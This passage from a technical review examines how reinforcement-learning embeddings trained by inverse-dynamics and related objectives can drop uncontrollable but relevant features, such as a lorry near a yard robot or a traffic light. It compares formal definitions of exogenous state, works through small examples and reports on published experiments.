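With distractors, the plain model lost two thirds of its return, while the model with action labels lost only 7%. Masks kept the latent actions almost as accurate as labels did, but the agents trained with masks still performed worse. On a second benchmark, in which a robot arm handles objects, adding moving videos to the background lowered the plain model's success rate from 0.85 to 0.64, while the masked model's stayed at 0.83. *BooST* (2026) also found latent-action models sensitive to moving distractors on the LIBERO robot tasks, and likewise attributes this to training them to reconstruct images.

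With masks, somebody decides explicitly and in advance that only the agent's own pixels count, while an inverse loss imposes that choice only indirectly. Fechner and colleagues see a risk in this and leave the input picture unmasked, since an agent's movement may depend on things around it, as with a rider on an electric scooter or a commuter on an escalator. In the yard, the lorry changes the robot's pixels directly only when it hits the robot. If the training videos contain no collisions and the robot never moves out of the way, predicting the robot's pixels doesn't require the model to record the lorry.

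## Controllable, exogenous and able to affect the agent

Whether an embedding that drops the lorry has failed depends on what its designers meant it to drop. Researchers call the unwanted features uncontrollable, exogenous or irrelevant, and sometimes use these words interchangeably, although their meanings differ. For example, the robot cannot control the lorry, which is exogenous under one common definition but not under another. The lorry is still relevant, because it greatly affects what the robot should do.

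### Three cases

Pathak and colleagues wanted the embedding to keep what the agent controls and what can affect it, and to drop only the rest, such as moving leaves. Their paper is inconsistent about what gets dropped. According to the abstract, the method ignores whatever "cannot affect the agent", which would keep the lorry, but where they explain the training, they write of ignoring features "not influenced by the agent's actions", which would drop it. A figure caption joins the two conditions with "or", so a feature that meets either one can be dropped. Read literally, this also removes the tyre marks that the robot leaves behind, which depend on its actions but don't affect it. All three descriptions exclude leaves and flickering screens, but they differ on things that the agent cannot influence but that can affect it.

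The phrase "affect the agent" is ambiguous too. The lorry can change where the robot ends up, by blocking or hitting it, and can also change the reward and the best action. A timed traffic light changes a driver's best action and, through fines, the reward, but it never moves the car. The formal definitions differ mostly in which of these effects they count.

### The strict definition

Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2022), in *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, imagine an agent with a camera walking along a lonely path beside a pond. Its position is the endogenous state, s. The exogenous state, ξ, contains the ducks, the people in the background, the swaying trees and the changing light. Their model, the Exogenous Block MDP, assumes that the probabilities for the next step split into two factors:

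T(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = T(s′ | s, a) · T(ξ′ | ξ).

The walker's next position depends on its present position and its action, and what the ducks do next depends on what they are doing now. The walker and the ducks do not affect each other. A feature is strictly exogenous only if the agent does not affect it and it does not affect anything the agent controls.

The lorry fails this test. Suppose the robot is one metre from the loading bay and drives forward. It reaches the bay if the bay is clear, and stays where it is if the lorry is there. If ξ includes the lorry, T(s′ | s, a) must give the same probability of arriving in both cases. If the lorry fills the bay one time in five, the best single value is 0.8, but the true probability is 1 when the bay is clear and 0 when the lorry is there. The screen doesn't cause this problem, because the robot is equally likely to arrive whichever advert is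 showing.

"Block" in the name refers to another assumption, that each observation can come from only one combination of s and ξ. An ideal encoder could then recover both from a single image. The assumption fails if a parked lorry looks just like a rolling one in a photograph, or if a wall hides the lorry. Byrd and colleagues, whose world model assumes the same two factors, say that their model could not handle something that hides the task from the camera. An object can do this without touching the robot.

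These assumptions let the agent ignore ξ, however complicated it is. If the pond has ten ducks and each can be in any of 100 places, there are 10²⁰ arrangements of the ducks, but the number of positions on the path is unchanged. The method of Efroni, Misra and colleagues needs an amount of data that does not depend directly on the number of exogenous states.

They also describe the exogenous state as having no effect on the agent's task. The two factors do not guarantee this, because neither includes the reward, which in the model can depend on anything in the observation. A traffic light on a timer satisfies the equation, since the car does not affect the light and the light does not alter what the brakes and steering wheel do, but the driver still has to watch it.

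*Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models* (Lamb, Islam and colleagues, 2022) uses the same factors but explains them more strictly. In this paper, exogenous things, such as cars on the far side of a divided motorway, "can never interact with the agent". The endogenous state includes objects that a robot arm can move and an obstacle that blocks the arm. By this account the lorry is endogenous, so dropping it from the embedding is a mistake.

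"Never" is a claim about the world, but a network learns only from recordings. If the lorry does not block or touch the robot in any recording, the equation fits the data perfectly with the lorry in ξ, and no one could tell from the data that this is wrong. The same is true of the cars beyond the divider until one of them breaks through it.

The equation can also allow several valid splits of the same problem into endogenous and exogenous state, as Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024) point out in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need*. Putting everything into s is always possible if randomness is allowed there, but it removes nothing. They therefore look for the split with the fewest endogenous states. If the robot has 50 possible positions and the screen shows three adverts in a fixed order, counting the screen as endogenous gives 150 states, and counting it as exogenous gives 50. Preferring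 fewer states removes the screen, but it also removes the lorry if the lorry never gets in the way in the recordings.

### The looser definition

Dietterich, Trimponias and Chen (2018), in *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, had earlier proposed a weaker condition. In the same notation, it is

P(s′, ξ′ | s, ξ, a) = P(s′ | s, ξ, a) · P(ξ′ | ξ).

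The only change is that the factor for s′ now includes ξ, so exogenous features can affect what the agent controls. The lorry is exogenous in this sense as long as its driver ignores the robot. Lamb and colleagues note that their own definition is stricter.

Dietterich and colleagues had problems such as running a mobile-phone network in mind. The operator wants few customers to suffer from low bandwidth, but demand and the weather vary whatever the operator does, which makes it hard to tell whether a change of settings helped. They assume that the reward is a sum of an exogenous part, which depends only on ξ, and an endogenous part, which may depend on s, ξ and a. The expected total reward under the best policy then splits in the same way:

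V(s, ξ) = V_exo(ξ) + V_end(s, ξ).

The agent's actions don't change V_exo, so a policy that is best for the endogenous part is best overall. But V_end still takes the exogenous state ξ as an input. Dietterich and colleagues subtract a noisy term from the reward and leave the exogenous features visible to the agent, so their result doesn't justify removing the lorry from an embedding.

Subtracting the exogenous part of the reward does not always make a policy's value easier to estimate. The estimate is an average over trial runs, and the number of runs needed grows with the variance of the total reward. Suppose the exogenous part has variance 4 and the endogenous part has variance 9. If the two are uncorrelated, the total has variance 13, and removing the exogenous part lowers it to 9. If they tend to offset each other, with a covariance of −3, the total has variance 7, and removing the exogenous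 part raises it to 9.

To find exogenous features in data, Dietterich and colleagues search for the largest part of the state that passes a test. Given that part's present value, the agent's state and action must add almost no information about its next value. A lorry passes this test if its driver has not seen the robot, which is also when the lorry is most dangerous. It fails if the driver brakes for the robot, because its next position then depends on where the robot is.

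Other researchers have kept the looser sense. In *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026), the standard example is a warehouse whose stock is endogenous and whose customers' demand is exogenous. Demand affects the stock, since a warehouse with 10 items on the shelf, 5 on order and a demand for 8 has 7 left. *Exploiting Exogenous Structure for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes the next endogenous state as a known function of the current state, the action and an exogenous input, and relates models of this form to discrete Markov decision processes in general by a structural equivalence. This is possible because one can relabel any randomness as an outside input, which leaves "exogenous" meaning little more than "random". For example, if a robot's wheels slip one time in ten, one can treat the roll of a ten-sided die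 somewhere else as the input that determines when they slip.

Similar names can refer to models with different assumptions. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (2022) calls its model an ExoMDP, almost the same name as the warehouse model's, but it uses the strict factors, which do not influence each other.

The definition of exogenous state changes what an agent has to learn. Under the strict definition, the agent can ignore exogenous state, such as nearby ducks, so the number of exogenous states hardly matters. Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, require only that exogenous features evolve independently of the agent's actions. Under this definition, an agent among lorries has to learn how they move. In their bounds on the reward an agent loses while learning, the number of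 exogenous states is the only size that appears in the leading terms, and they prove that no method can avoid this dependence.

### Relevance as a separate question

Neither definition refers to the best action. *Sparsity in Partially Controllable Linear Systems* (Efroni, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) examines when an uncontrollable feature affects the best action. Its example is a wind farm with sensors spread over a wide region. The turbines barely affect the wind, but they have to turn to face it. Some of the sensors, perhaps those behind a mountain, are irrelevant to how the turbines should turn.

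Their model divides the state into a controllable part c, an uncontrollable but relevant part w, and an irrelevant part n. With u for the control input and random disturbances left out, the equations are

c′ = A₁c + A₁₂w + B₁u
w′ = A₂w
n′ = A₃n + A₃₂w.

The term A₁₂w is the effect of the wind on the turbine. No term makes c or w depend on n. Efroni, Kakade and colleagues prove that the best controller does not need n as an input, even when n changes the total cost. It must account for both the current value of w and how w will develop.

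The smallest version of one of their examples shows why. Let y be the yard robot's distance from its intended line and w a gust of wind, with y′ = y + w + u and w′ = ρw. The number ρ sets how much of the gust remains one step later, and each step costs y² + w² + u². Solving the equations gives the best correction as

u = −0.62y − kw, with k = 0.62 for ρ = 0 and k = 0.94 for ρ = 0.9.

The robot should push back about 50% harder against a gust that lasts. If its embedding has dropped w, the robot can respond only to y, after the wind has moved it.

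Relevance and control therefore need separate labels. In *Denoised MDPs*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2022) combine the two in a grid, using the example of a person who opens a curtain to let in sunlight. The person controls the curtain, which matters to the goal. The moving curtain also scares away a bird, which does not matter to the goal. The weather matters but is beyond the person's control, and a distant plane is neither controllable nor relevant. They conclude that the best plan depends only on the curtain, because opening it is right whatever the weather.

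Liu, Huang and colleagues dispute this conclusion in *Learning World Models with Identifiable Factorization*, using driving as an example. A driver has to respond to surrounding vehicles and the weather on the road, even though both fall in the same cell of the grid as the weather outside the window. They argue that a policy needs all the features that influence the reward, whether or not the agent can control them.

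Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Wang and colleagues warn against ignoring the wind when sailing or the traffic lights when driving. They discard an uncontrollable feature only if it evolves independently, does not influence anything controllable, and affects the reward only by adding a separate term. Liu and colleagues call a feature uncontrollable if the action has no direct link to it, even if the feature influences everything else. They count other cars as uncontrollable because the agent influences them only indirectly, such as when their drivers react to it cutting in.

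The lorry would fail Wang and colleagues' conditions for removal even if it could not block the robot. A feature adds a separate term to the reward only if it changes the reward by the same amount whatever the agent does. Suppose driving into the bay with a parcel earns +1 when the bay is clear and −99 when the lorry is arriving, while waiting earns 0 either way. The lorry then lowers the reward by 100 if the robot drives in and by nothing if it waits. The curtain example does not quite meet the condition either, since the light that enters depends on both the weather and the curtain. It still works because opening the curtain never makes things worse. If opening it took effort, the person would do better to leave it closed on a dark day.

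*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) presents a world model that gives each cell of the grid its own part of the embedding. The model feeds the action only to the two controllable parts and is trained to predict the reward from the two relevant parts, one of which is uncontrollable. On ten tasks from the training data, this raised the planning score from 0.175 to 0.199, on a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1. Such a model could encode the lorry in the uncontrollable, relevant part, but only if the recorded rewards reflect the danger. If the recordings contain no collisions or near misses, information about the lorry does not improve the reward prediction, so the training objective does not favour putting it in a relevant part. Jha and colleagues checked the separation by changing only the background of the scene, which tests distractors and not hazards.

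### Six hard cases

The table applies the definitions to six features. Its columns follow, in order, the stated aim of Pathak and colleagues, the looser condition of Dietterich and colleagues, the two factors of Efroni, Misra and colleagues, the explanation by Lamb and colleagues, and the categories of Liu and colleagues.

| Feature | Should the embedding keep it? | Exogenous, loose sense | Exogenous, strict sense | Can it interact with the agent? | Control and relevance |
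|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising screen | No | Yes | Yes | No | Uncontrollable, irrelevant |
| Lorry whose driver ignores the robot | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Uncontrollable, relevant |
| Cars beyond a motorway divider | No | Yes | Yes | No, while the divider holds | Uncontrollable, irrelevant |
| Traffic light on a timer | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Uncontrollable, relevant |
| Obstacle that a robot arm cannot move | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Uncontrollable, relevant |
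| Mentor's stop signal that cuts the motors | Yes | No, if the mentor watches the robot | No | Yes | Uncontrollable, relevant |

The traffic light's entries in two columns are unclear because they depend on whether a fine counts as an effect on the agent. The light is also the only feature in the table that is strictly exogenous but still relevant, so a method that correctly removes everything strictly exogenous would remove it.

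Whether the stop signal is controllable, exogenous or able to affect the agent depends on how it works. A mentor who watches the robot is more likely to press the button when the robot drives badly, so the robot's actions influence the signal indirectly. If the mentor watches only the lorry and presses the button whenever it moves, the signal is exogenous in the loose sense, like the lorry itself. If the button lights a lamp instead of cutting the motors, and ignoring the lamp carries no penalty, the signal does not meet Liu and colleagues' definition of relevance. That definition requires a causal chain from the feature to the reward, and the lamp does not cause the damage that the lorry does. The robot should still obey the lamp, since it may be the only sign of a lorry that the camera cannot see.

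### Why the lorry fits neither slot

The lorry can block the robot, so it cannot go into ξ in the strict model. The two factors alone allow it in s, which then holds both positions. But Efroni, Misra and colleagues describe s as the information that the agent can manipulate, and the robot cannot manipulate the lorry. The theorems about what action prediction recovers also need further assumptions about s, and putting the lorry in s violates those assumptions.

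Lamb and colleagues, like Levine and colleagues, assume that the endogenous state is deterministic, so s and a together fix s′ exactly and all the randomness has to be in ξ. A driver who may or may not set off in the next second puts randomness into s. Efroni, Misra and colleagues allow a little randomness in s, but their method limits it to 1/(4SH), where S is the number of endogenous states and H is the number of steps in an episode. With 100 states and 60 steps, the limit is 1/24,000. A driver with a 1-in-100 chance of setting off at each step is far over it.

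Lamb and colleagues also assume that the agent can get from any endogenous state to any other within some fixed number of steps. If s holds only the robot's position and the yard has 50 positions in a row, 49 steps are always enough. If s also includes the lorry, the robot must also be able to get from "lorry in the bay" to "lorry at the gate". The robot can only wait for the driver, who may stay parked for any length of time, so no fixed number of steps is always enough.

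An obstacle in the path of a robot arm does not cause these problems if it is always in the same place. The arm's possible movements are then fixed, so s only has to contain the arm's position. The problems arise if people keep moving the obstacle, because its position then varies in ways that the arm does not determine and cannot undo.

A lorry on a strict timetable would move deterministically, as long as the image showed what point in the timetable it had reached. The robot could then reach nearly any combination of its own position and the lorry's by driving to the right place and waiting. But once the lorry has crushed the robot, no sequence of actions leads back to a working robot, so a model that includes the accident breaks the assumption that every state can be reached from every other, even when the lorry runs on time.

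## Which hazards action prediction keeps

The theorems about action prediction assume that the state has two parts, and they do not cover the lorry because it fits neither. We can still calculate whether keeping information about the lorry would lower the training loss. This section starts with dangers that depend on the agent's own position, because a single-step inverse model can lose information about even those.

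### Six stops on a ring

Lamb and colleagues illustrate the problem with a cycle of six states, where an embedding can fail in the same way as the one that confused metre 2 with metre 5. For example, a robot might move one stop forward or back at each step around a circular track with stops numbered 1 to 6. If the encoder outputs P at stops 1 and 4, Q at stops 2 and 5, and R at stops 3 and 6, each change of letter reveals the action, so the inverse loss is zero even though the encoder has merged opposite stops. If there is an open pit beside stop 2, the embedding does not show whether the robot is at stop 2 or stop 5.

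This happens because the loss only compares the outcomes of different actions taken from the same state. Efroni and colleagues show that a single-step model may merge two states if no single state leads to both in one move. The robot reaches stop 2 from stops 1 and 3, and stop 5 from stops 4 and 6, so no stop leads to both in one move.

Lamb and colleagues found the same error on a real robot arm. Over six hours, they recorded 14,000 random moves on a three-by-three grid with walls between some of the cells. The single-step model merged the three positions in the middle row, as the theory predicts. A probe identified the arm's position correctly 87% of the time from this model's embedding, compared with 99.8% from a multi-step model's embedding.

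Hutter and Hansen (2022) show in *Uniqueness and Complexity of Inverse MDP Models* that longer-range predictions cannot, in general, be worked out from a single-step model. One of their examples amounts to two rooms, A and B. In room A, the agent's action decides whether it stays or goes to B, but in room B its actions make no difference. In one version, chance decides at each step whether the agent leaves B. In the other, the agent always returns to A on the next step. The single-step model is the same for both versions, because the action can be inferred from any transition that starts in A but from none that starts in B.

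Suppose the agent picks actions at random, starts in A, and is in A again two steps later. If leaving B is a matter of chance, the agent is equally likely to have stayed in A or gone to B on its first move. If B always sends it back, it is twice as likely to have gone to B as to have stayed. This difference shows up only over two steps, and it would matter a great deal if B were a trap. Hutter and Hansen expect such failures to be rare, and in their tests on random worlds, the single-step and two-step models together determined the rest.

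### Predicting the whole path

Efroni and colleagues avoid the merger by predicting the entire path that led to an observation. Their algorithm, Predictive Path Elimination, keeps a list of paths, which are sequences of actions fixed in advance. At each stage it extends every path by every possible action, runs the extended paths many times from the same starting point, and trains a classifier to tell from the final observation which path the agent took. If the classifier cannot distinguish two paths, they probably end in the same state, and the algorithm deletes one of them.

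The yard robot has four possible paths of two moves. Forward-back and back-forward both end where the robot started, so the best classifier gives each a probability of one half on pictures taken there. The algorithm measures the average difference between the probabilities the classifier gives two paths. The difference is 0 for this pair, but 0.5 for forward-forward and forward-back. With four paths the cut-off is about 0.16, so the algorithm deletes one of this pair and keeps the other three paths. By the tenth move it compares only 20 paths instead of the possible 1,024.

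The paths do not depend on anything the robot sees, so the advert on the screen carries no information about which path the robot took. The number of runs required grows quadratically with the number of endogenous states.

Efroni and colleagues tested Predictive Path Elimination on a simulated combination lock. Each step offers ten actions, only one of them stays on the best route, and a wrong choice can't be undone. The method solved locks of 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps. An otherwise similar agent with a single-step inverse model solved none of them, and had trouble telling apart two good states that never follow from the same earlier state. However, Predictive Path Elimination requires the agent to return to the same starting state before every run, which a robot in a working yard could seldom do.

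### AC-State and its bottleneck

The method of Lamb and colleagues, AC-State, learns from one long recording without restarts. It takes two observations that are k steps apart and predicts only the first action in between, with the loss

L = −log q(a_t | φ(x_t), φ(x_{t+k}), k),

where training picks k at random between 1 and a maximum K.

Suppose the robot on the ring can also stay where it is, and picks one of its three actions at random. A single-step model still gains nothing by distinguishing opposite stops. But over two steps, a robot that went from stop 1 to stop 5 must have moved back twice, while one that went from stop 1 to stop 2 moved forward once and stayed put once, in either order. Stops 2 and 5 share the letter Q, so a model that merges opposite stops can't tell these cases apart. The letters before and after then carry no information about the first action, and its uncertainty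 remains at 1.58 bits. With six distinct embeddings, that uncertainty falls to an average of 0.97 bits. The two-step loss therefore rewards the encoder for representing whether the robot is beside the pit.

AC-State looks for the encoder with the fewest distinct outputs among those that predict actions with the lowest loss, because an encoder that copied the whole image would predict actions equally well. In practice, a bottleneck replaces each embedding with the nearest entry in a limited list of codes. If the list is too short, the embedding loses parts of the agent's own state. In a maze with 68 states, the agent explored only 81% of the states with a list of 50 codes, but all of them with 80.

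Keeping a feature that doesn't help predict actions uses up codes, so training favors dropping it. In the robot-arm experiment, Lamb and colleagues counted the television, flashing lights, toy birds and people moving about in the background as distractions. In another test, the image showed the agent and eight others, each in its own maze, and AC-State recovered the agent's position almost perfectly while ignoring the others. That was the right result there, since the other agents could never enter its maze.

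### How many steps are enough

Lamb and colleagues set K to the diameter D, the number of moves that always suffices to get from any state to any other. Levine and colleagues prove that this K can be too small. Their counterexample has four states, arranged like a depot with two loops of track. One loop has one stop besides the depot, and the other has two. The robot chooses a loop at the depot and otherwise follows the track.

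Here D is 3. One move after leaving the depot, the robot is at the short loop's stop or at the long loop's first stop. After two moves it is at the long loop's second stop or back at the depot. It takes four moves before the robot could be at either the short loop's stop or the long loop's second stop, depending on which loop it chose first. With K = 3, a model never has to tell these two stops apart and may merge them.

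The witness distance between two states is the smallest number k such that some third state leads to both in exactly k moves. From that third state, no single first action can lead to both, because the state after that action would then lead to both in only k − 1 moves. A model that looks k steps ahead therefore always benefits from separating the two states.

Levine and colleagues prove that a finite witness distance is never more than 2D² + D. They also construct environments in which AC-State fails for every K up to roughly D²/2, so any sufficient bound must grow at least as fast as D². For a yard with 50 positions in a row, D is 49 and the bound is 4,851 steps. Levine and colleagues call the failures "edge cases", and K = D is enough if the agent can stay put in at least one state, so a yard robot that can wait needs at most 49 steps.

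No number of steps is enough if the witness distance is infinite, which happens when the movement is periodic. Suppose both loops from the depot have two stops, so the robot returns to the depot after every third move, whichever loop it takes. AC-State needs only three codes, for the depot, the left loop and the right loop, because the loop alone reveals the choice. But the code for the left loop doesn't show whether the next move leads to another stop or to the depot.

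Levine and colleagues correct this by adding a forward loss, which penalises the encoder when the current code and the action do not determine the next code. Their method, ACDF, combines this loss with the larger K. On a maze with periodic movement, AC-State learned a usable encoder in 1 of 20 training runs and ACDF in 19. On an ordinary maze, both succeeded in all 20.

Adding the forward loss does not fix the encoder's failure on the ring of six stops if the robot has to move at every step, because the letters P, Q and R already predict each other perfectly. The robot alternates between odd and even stops whatever it does, so whether its stop is odd or even counts as an exogenous feature, like a traffic light on a timer. The three-letter encoder is therefore correct by the definition of Levine and colleagues, and it is also the smallest. But the robot needs both the letter and whether the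 stop is odd or even to tell that it is beside the pit. An encoder can meet the theoretical standard exactly and still leave out a fixed danger in a place that the robot visits.

### What dropping a feature costs

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models*, give a formula for what an encoder loses by leaving something out. For actions measured as numbers and scored by squared error, the lowest possible inverse loss rises by

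(1/d) · E‖μ_X − μ_U‖²,

where d is the number of coordinates in an action, μ_X is the average action given the two full images, and μ_U is the average action given only their embeddings. If the yard robot moves by −1 or +1 with equal probability and the encoder merges the two outcomes, the best guess changes from the true action to 0, and the loss rises by 1.

The formula also shows that an encoder can drop any feature that doesn't change the best guess about the action, without increasing prediction error. When the inverse model outputs probabilities, dropping a feature increases the loss by the number of bits by which that feature would have reduced uncertainty about the action.

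Shi and colleagues recorded the block-pushing task Push-T in 24 colour schemes. An inverse loss raised planning success from 9% to 77%. With a single colour scheme, it raised success only from 72% to 88%. The colours could still be read from the embeddings, which was possible because the model had no bottleneck limiting it to a few codes.

### A moving floor and a blocking lorry

None of these papers calculates what happens to a hazard, but we can do so for some simple invented examples in the yard. Suppose the robot drives over a conveyor belt. It commands a step of −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the belt adds either 0 or 2, also with equal probability. A light beside the belt shows whether it is moving. If the robot moves −1 or +3 in total, only one action is possible. Half the time it moves +1, which could be a step of +1 on a still belt or −1 on a moving one. Without the light,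 the embeddings carry an average of 0.5 bits about the action. With the light they carry the full bit, so training the encoder to predict actions favors keeping the light, even though the robot can't control it.

However dangerous the belt is, the encoder benefits from recording it only when it makes the outcomes of different actions look alike. If a more violent belt adds 0 or 10, the robot ends up at −1, +1, +9 or +11. The inverse model can infer the action from any of these positions alone, so recording the light doesn't help. A belt that always adds 2 doesn't need recording either, because the inverse model can learn to subtract 2.

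Now suppose the lorry sometimes blocks the robot in both directions. If the robot moves, its movement reveals the action. If it does not move, either command remains equally likely. Knowing where the lorry was does not change this, so keeping the lorry's position does not help a single-step model predict the action. The position does not help if the lorry blocks only the way forward either, because a robot that has not moved must then have tried to go forward.

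This changes if the robot also has a command to wait. A robot that stays put may then have been waiting or blocked, and knowing whether the lorry is there helps to tell which. With three equally likely commands and an even chance of being blocked, recording this lowers the average uncertainty about the command from 1 bit to 0.79 bits.

A model that looks two steps ahead can benefit from encoding the lorry even without a command to wait. Suppose the lorry blocks each of the two moves with an even chance, independently, and the robot ends up one metre further forward. Exactly one move was then blocked. If the second was blocked, the first command was forward, but if the first was blocked, that command could have been either. The first command was therefore forward with a probability of 3/4, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty. If the first embedding shows whether the lorry was in the way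 at the start, the average uncertainty falls to 0.5 bits. The robot ends up one metre from its starting point in half of all cases, and knowing about the lorry doesn't help in the other half, so the average gain is about 0.16 bits.

Multi-step prediction therefore encourages an encoder to keep information about a lorry that has been getting in the way, but not about one that has only driven past.

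### Collisions and careful drivers

A collision that destroys the robot gives the inverse model much less to learn from. If the recording stops when the lorry hits the robot, there is no later picture to pair with the earlier ones, so the model never trains on the collision's effects.

The surviving runs can contain indirect evidence of the danger. Suppose in half of the runs a lorry stands just in front of the robot at the first step, and driving forward is fatal. Among the survivors that are back at their starting point after two moves, those that faced a lorry must have reversed first. Recording whether there was a lorry lowers the uncertainty about the first action in this group from 0.92 to 0.67 bits. A single-step model gets no such evidence, because each surviving robot's movement already reveals its action. Obtaining the evidence this way would also require letting robots drive into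 lorries.

Recordings of a careful human operator are a safer source of training data. Suppose the lorry is moving half of the time, and the operator tells the robot to wait when the lorry is moving and to go forward when it is stationary. The wheels slip on half of the forward commands, and the robot stays where it was. Given only the robot's position before and after each command, the average uncertainty about the command is 0.69 bits. It falls to zero if the embedding also shows whether the lorry is moving.

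However, the theory excludes this source. Hutter and Hansen note that an uncontrolled part of the state drops out of the inverse model if the behaviour policy ignores it. AC-State's guarantee requires such a policy, for example one that picks actions at random, so that distractors carry no information about the actions. An operator who brakes for lorries violates this requirement. Picking the driving actions at random would satisfy it, but the actions would then no longer show that the operator was paying attention to the lorry.

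### Hazards missing from the training data

Encoding a hazard lowers the inverse model's loss only if the hazard changes how the model should infer actions from the transitions in the training data. Because the loss is an average, the gain depends on how often this happens. If the conveyor belt moves in one step out of a thousand instead of every second step, the gain from recording its light falls from 0.5 bits to about 0.006. A bottleneck or a forward loss can easily outweigh so small a gain, however much damage the belt does when it moves.

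A hazard that never occurs in the data has no effect on the encoder's training. Efroni and colleagues point out that a model's predictions for pairs of observations outside its training data don't affect the loss, so those predictions can be arbitrary. If no lorry ever entered a yard in the training data, an image of the yard with a lorry in it may get an unusual embedding by accident, or the same embedding as the empty yard. Results from Shi and colleagues suggest that encoders can be unreliable on unfamiliar images. Their model had a success rate of 13% on Push-T when the colours differed from those in training, although the task was the same.

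## Uncontrollable features that matter for the task

An inverse-dynamics embedding can omit a feature that appears in every training image and determines every reward. Rakelly and colleagues proved this for an ideal encoder and observed it in a trained one. The policy that chose the actions in the training data can affect whether a feature is omitted. Whether the omission does harm depends on how the agent uses the embedding.

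### A car at a traffic light

The proof relies on a definition of a sufficient embedding, which has a weaker and a stricter version. In the weaker version, two states may share an embedding only if the same action is best in both. The stricter version also requires every action to have the same value in both states, where an action's value is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. Suppose the yard robot should drive forward whether it is two or ten metres from the loading bay, and later rewards count for less. An embedding that merges the two positions is then sufficient only under the weaker version. Rakelly and colleagues use the stricter version because a learning algorithm may fail to find the best policy even when the embedding can express it.

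A training objective is called sufficient only if every embedding that maximises it is sufficient, so a single insufficient one makes the objective fail. Failure therefore means that training can lose something the agent needs, but it doesn't show how often this will happen.

Rakelly and colleagues give a counterexample for inverse dynamics in which a self-driving car approaches a traffic light and can either stop or go. The car receives a reward of 1 for obeying the light and 0 for disobeying it.

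| Present state | Action | Next state | Reward there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching a red light | Stop | Standing at red | 1 |
| Approaching a red light | Go | Past a red light | 0 |
| Approaching a green light | Stop | Standing at green | 0 |
| Approaching a green light | Go | Past a green light | 1 |

Suppose the encoder gives the two approaching states the same embedding. The inverse model still predicts every action perfectly, because a stationary car must have stopped and a car past the light must have gone. But the car has to make the same choice at red and at green. If the colours are equally common, either choice is right half the time. Rakelly and colleagues computed the best policy for the merged states and found that it earned a return of 0.5, compared with the optimal 1.0.

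Training the embedding to also predict the immediate reward does not fix this. The car has received no reward yet in either of the merged states, so predicting reward does not require distinguishing them. The embedding does separate good outcomes from bad ones after the car has acted, so it can account for every reward as it arrives without helping the car choose an action. In the yard, an embedding trained this way could represent a collision that has already happened but not an approaching one.

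The counterexample would fail if the embedding and the action together had to predict the next reward, because going earns 1 at green and 0 at red. If the harm comes several steps after the action that leads to it, the prediction would have to cover rewards that far ahead.

### What forward information keeps

Rakelly and colleagues also examined an objective that they call forward information:

I(Z′; Z, A) = H(Z′) − H(Z′ | Z, A).

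The first term increases as the embedding varies more, so an encoder with constant output scores zero. The second term subtracts the variation that the current embedding and action fail to predict. At the traffic light, with random actions and equally common colours, the car is equally likely to end up in any of four states. An embedding that keeps all four states distinct scores 2 bits, because the colour and the action together determine the outcome. Merging the two approaching states leaves one bit of uncertainty about the outcome and lowers the score to 1 bit. The inverse objective gives both embeddings the same score.

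Every embedding that maximises forward information is sufficient, in the strict sense, for any reward that depends only on the state. The full state is itself a possible embedding, and no other embedding can carry more information about the next state. An embedding that reaches the maximum must therefore carry, together with the action, all the information about the next state that the full state and the action carry. All later rewards depend on the next state and what follows it, so once the embedding and the action are known, the full state adds no information about the total future reward. If two states have the same embedding, each action must then have the same value in both.

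The proof assumes perfect models and training data that reach every state. An embedding that maximises forward information must also retain everything predictable, including roadside objects that don't affect the driving. Suppose the lorry is moving half the time and has a 0.9 probability of staying in the same state, moving or stopped, from one second to the next. Recording whether it is moving adds 0.53 bits to the forward information, but nothing to the inverse objective if the robot acts at random and the lorry never gets in its way. An advertising screen that switches between two adverts with the same regularity would also add 0.53 bits. Rakelly and colleagues conjecture that an embedding sufficient for any policy must carry at least as much information as the smallest one that maximises forward information. If they are right, making the embedding smaller requires some knowledge of the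 task.

According to a footnote in their paper, the guarantee has a gap because forward information can fail if the reward also depends on the action. For example, a lamp might take a new random colour at every step, and an agent might earn a reward only when its action matches the present colour. The colour determines which action earns the reward, but it does not help predict the next state, so the embedding can drop it.

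### Catching fruit

To test whether trained networks lose features in this way, Rakelly and colleagues used a simple video game called catcher, in which the agent moves a paddle left or right to catch a piece of fruit falling from the top of the screen. The game ends with a positive reward if the agent catches the fruit and a negative reward if it misses. The agent cannot affect the fruit's position.

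They recorded 50,000 moves by a player that acted at random and sometimes caught the fruit by accident. From pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, an encoder computed an embedding of 256 numbers and learned to support action prediction. A bottleneck squeezed out as much other information as it could without making the predictions worse. They then froze the encoder and trained a game-playing agent whose only view of the game was the embedding. Other networks tried to read the positions of the paddle and the fruit from the embedding, with these average errors:

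| Training objective | Background | Paddle error | Fruit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward information | Plain | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Inverse dynamics | Plain | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Forward information | Random circles | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Inverse dynamics | Random circles | 0.15 | 0.47 |

Agents that used the inverse-dynamics embedding learned more slowly and ended with lower returns. The gap widened when ten coloured circles, redrawn at every step, filled the background. An agent that learned directly from these images made no progress. Rakelly and colleagues suggest that an encoder that isn't required to keep the fruit may record the circles instead. The paddle error stayed at 0.15, though, so the clutter made only the fruit harder to recover. Circles that bounced around the screen gave similar results.

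In a further test, Rakelly and colleagues took the optimal action values from an agent that knew the true positions and trained new agents to reproduce them from each frozen embedding. The average error was about the same for both embeddings, but the agents with the inverse-dynamics embedding still played worse. The researchers suspect that small errors in a few states can greatly change an agent's behaviour. An engineer who checks only an embedding's average error could therefore overlook a missing hazard that matters a great deal, but only in a few states.

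They compare the fruit to a stoplight. A car does not control the light's colour, so its embedding may omit the colour, and the car may then run a red light.

### A patch in the corner

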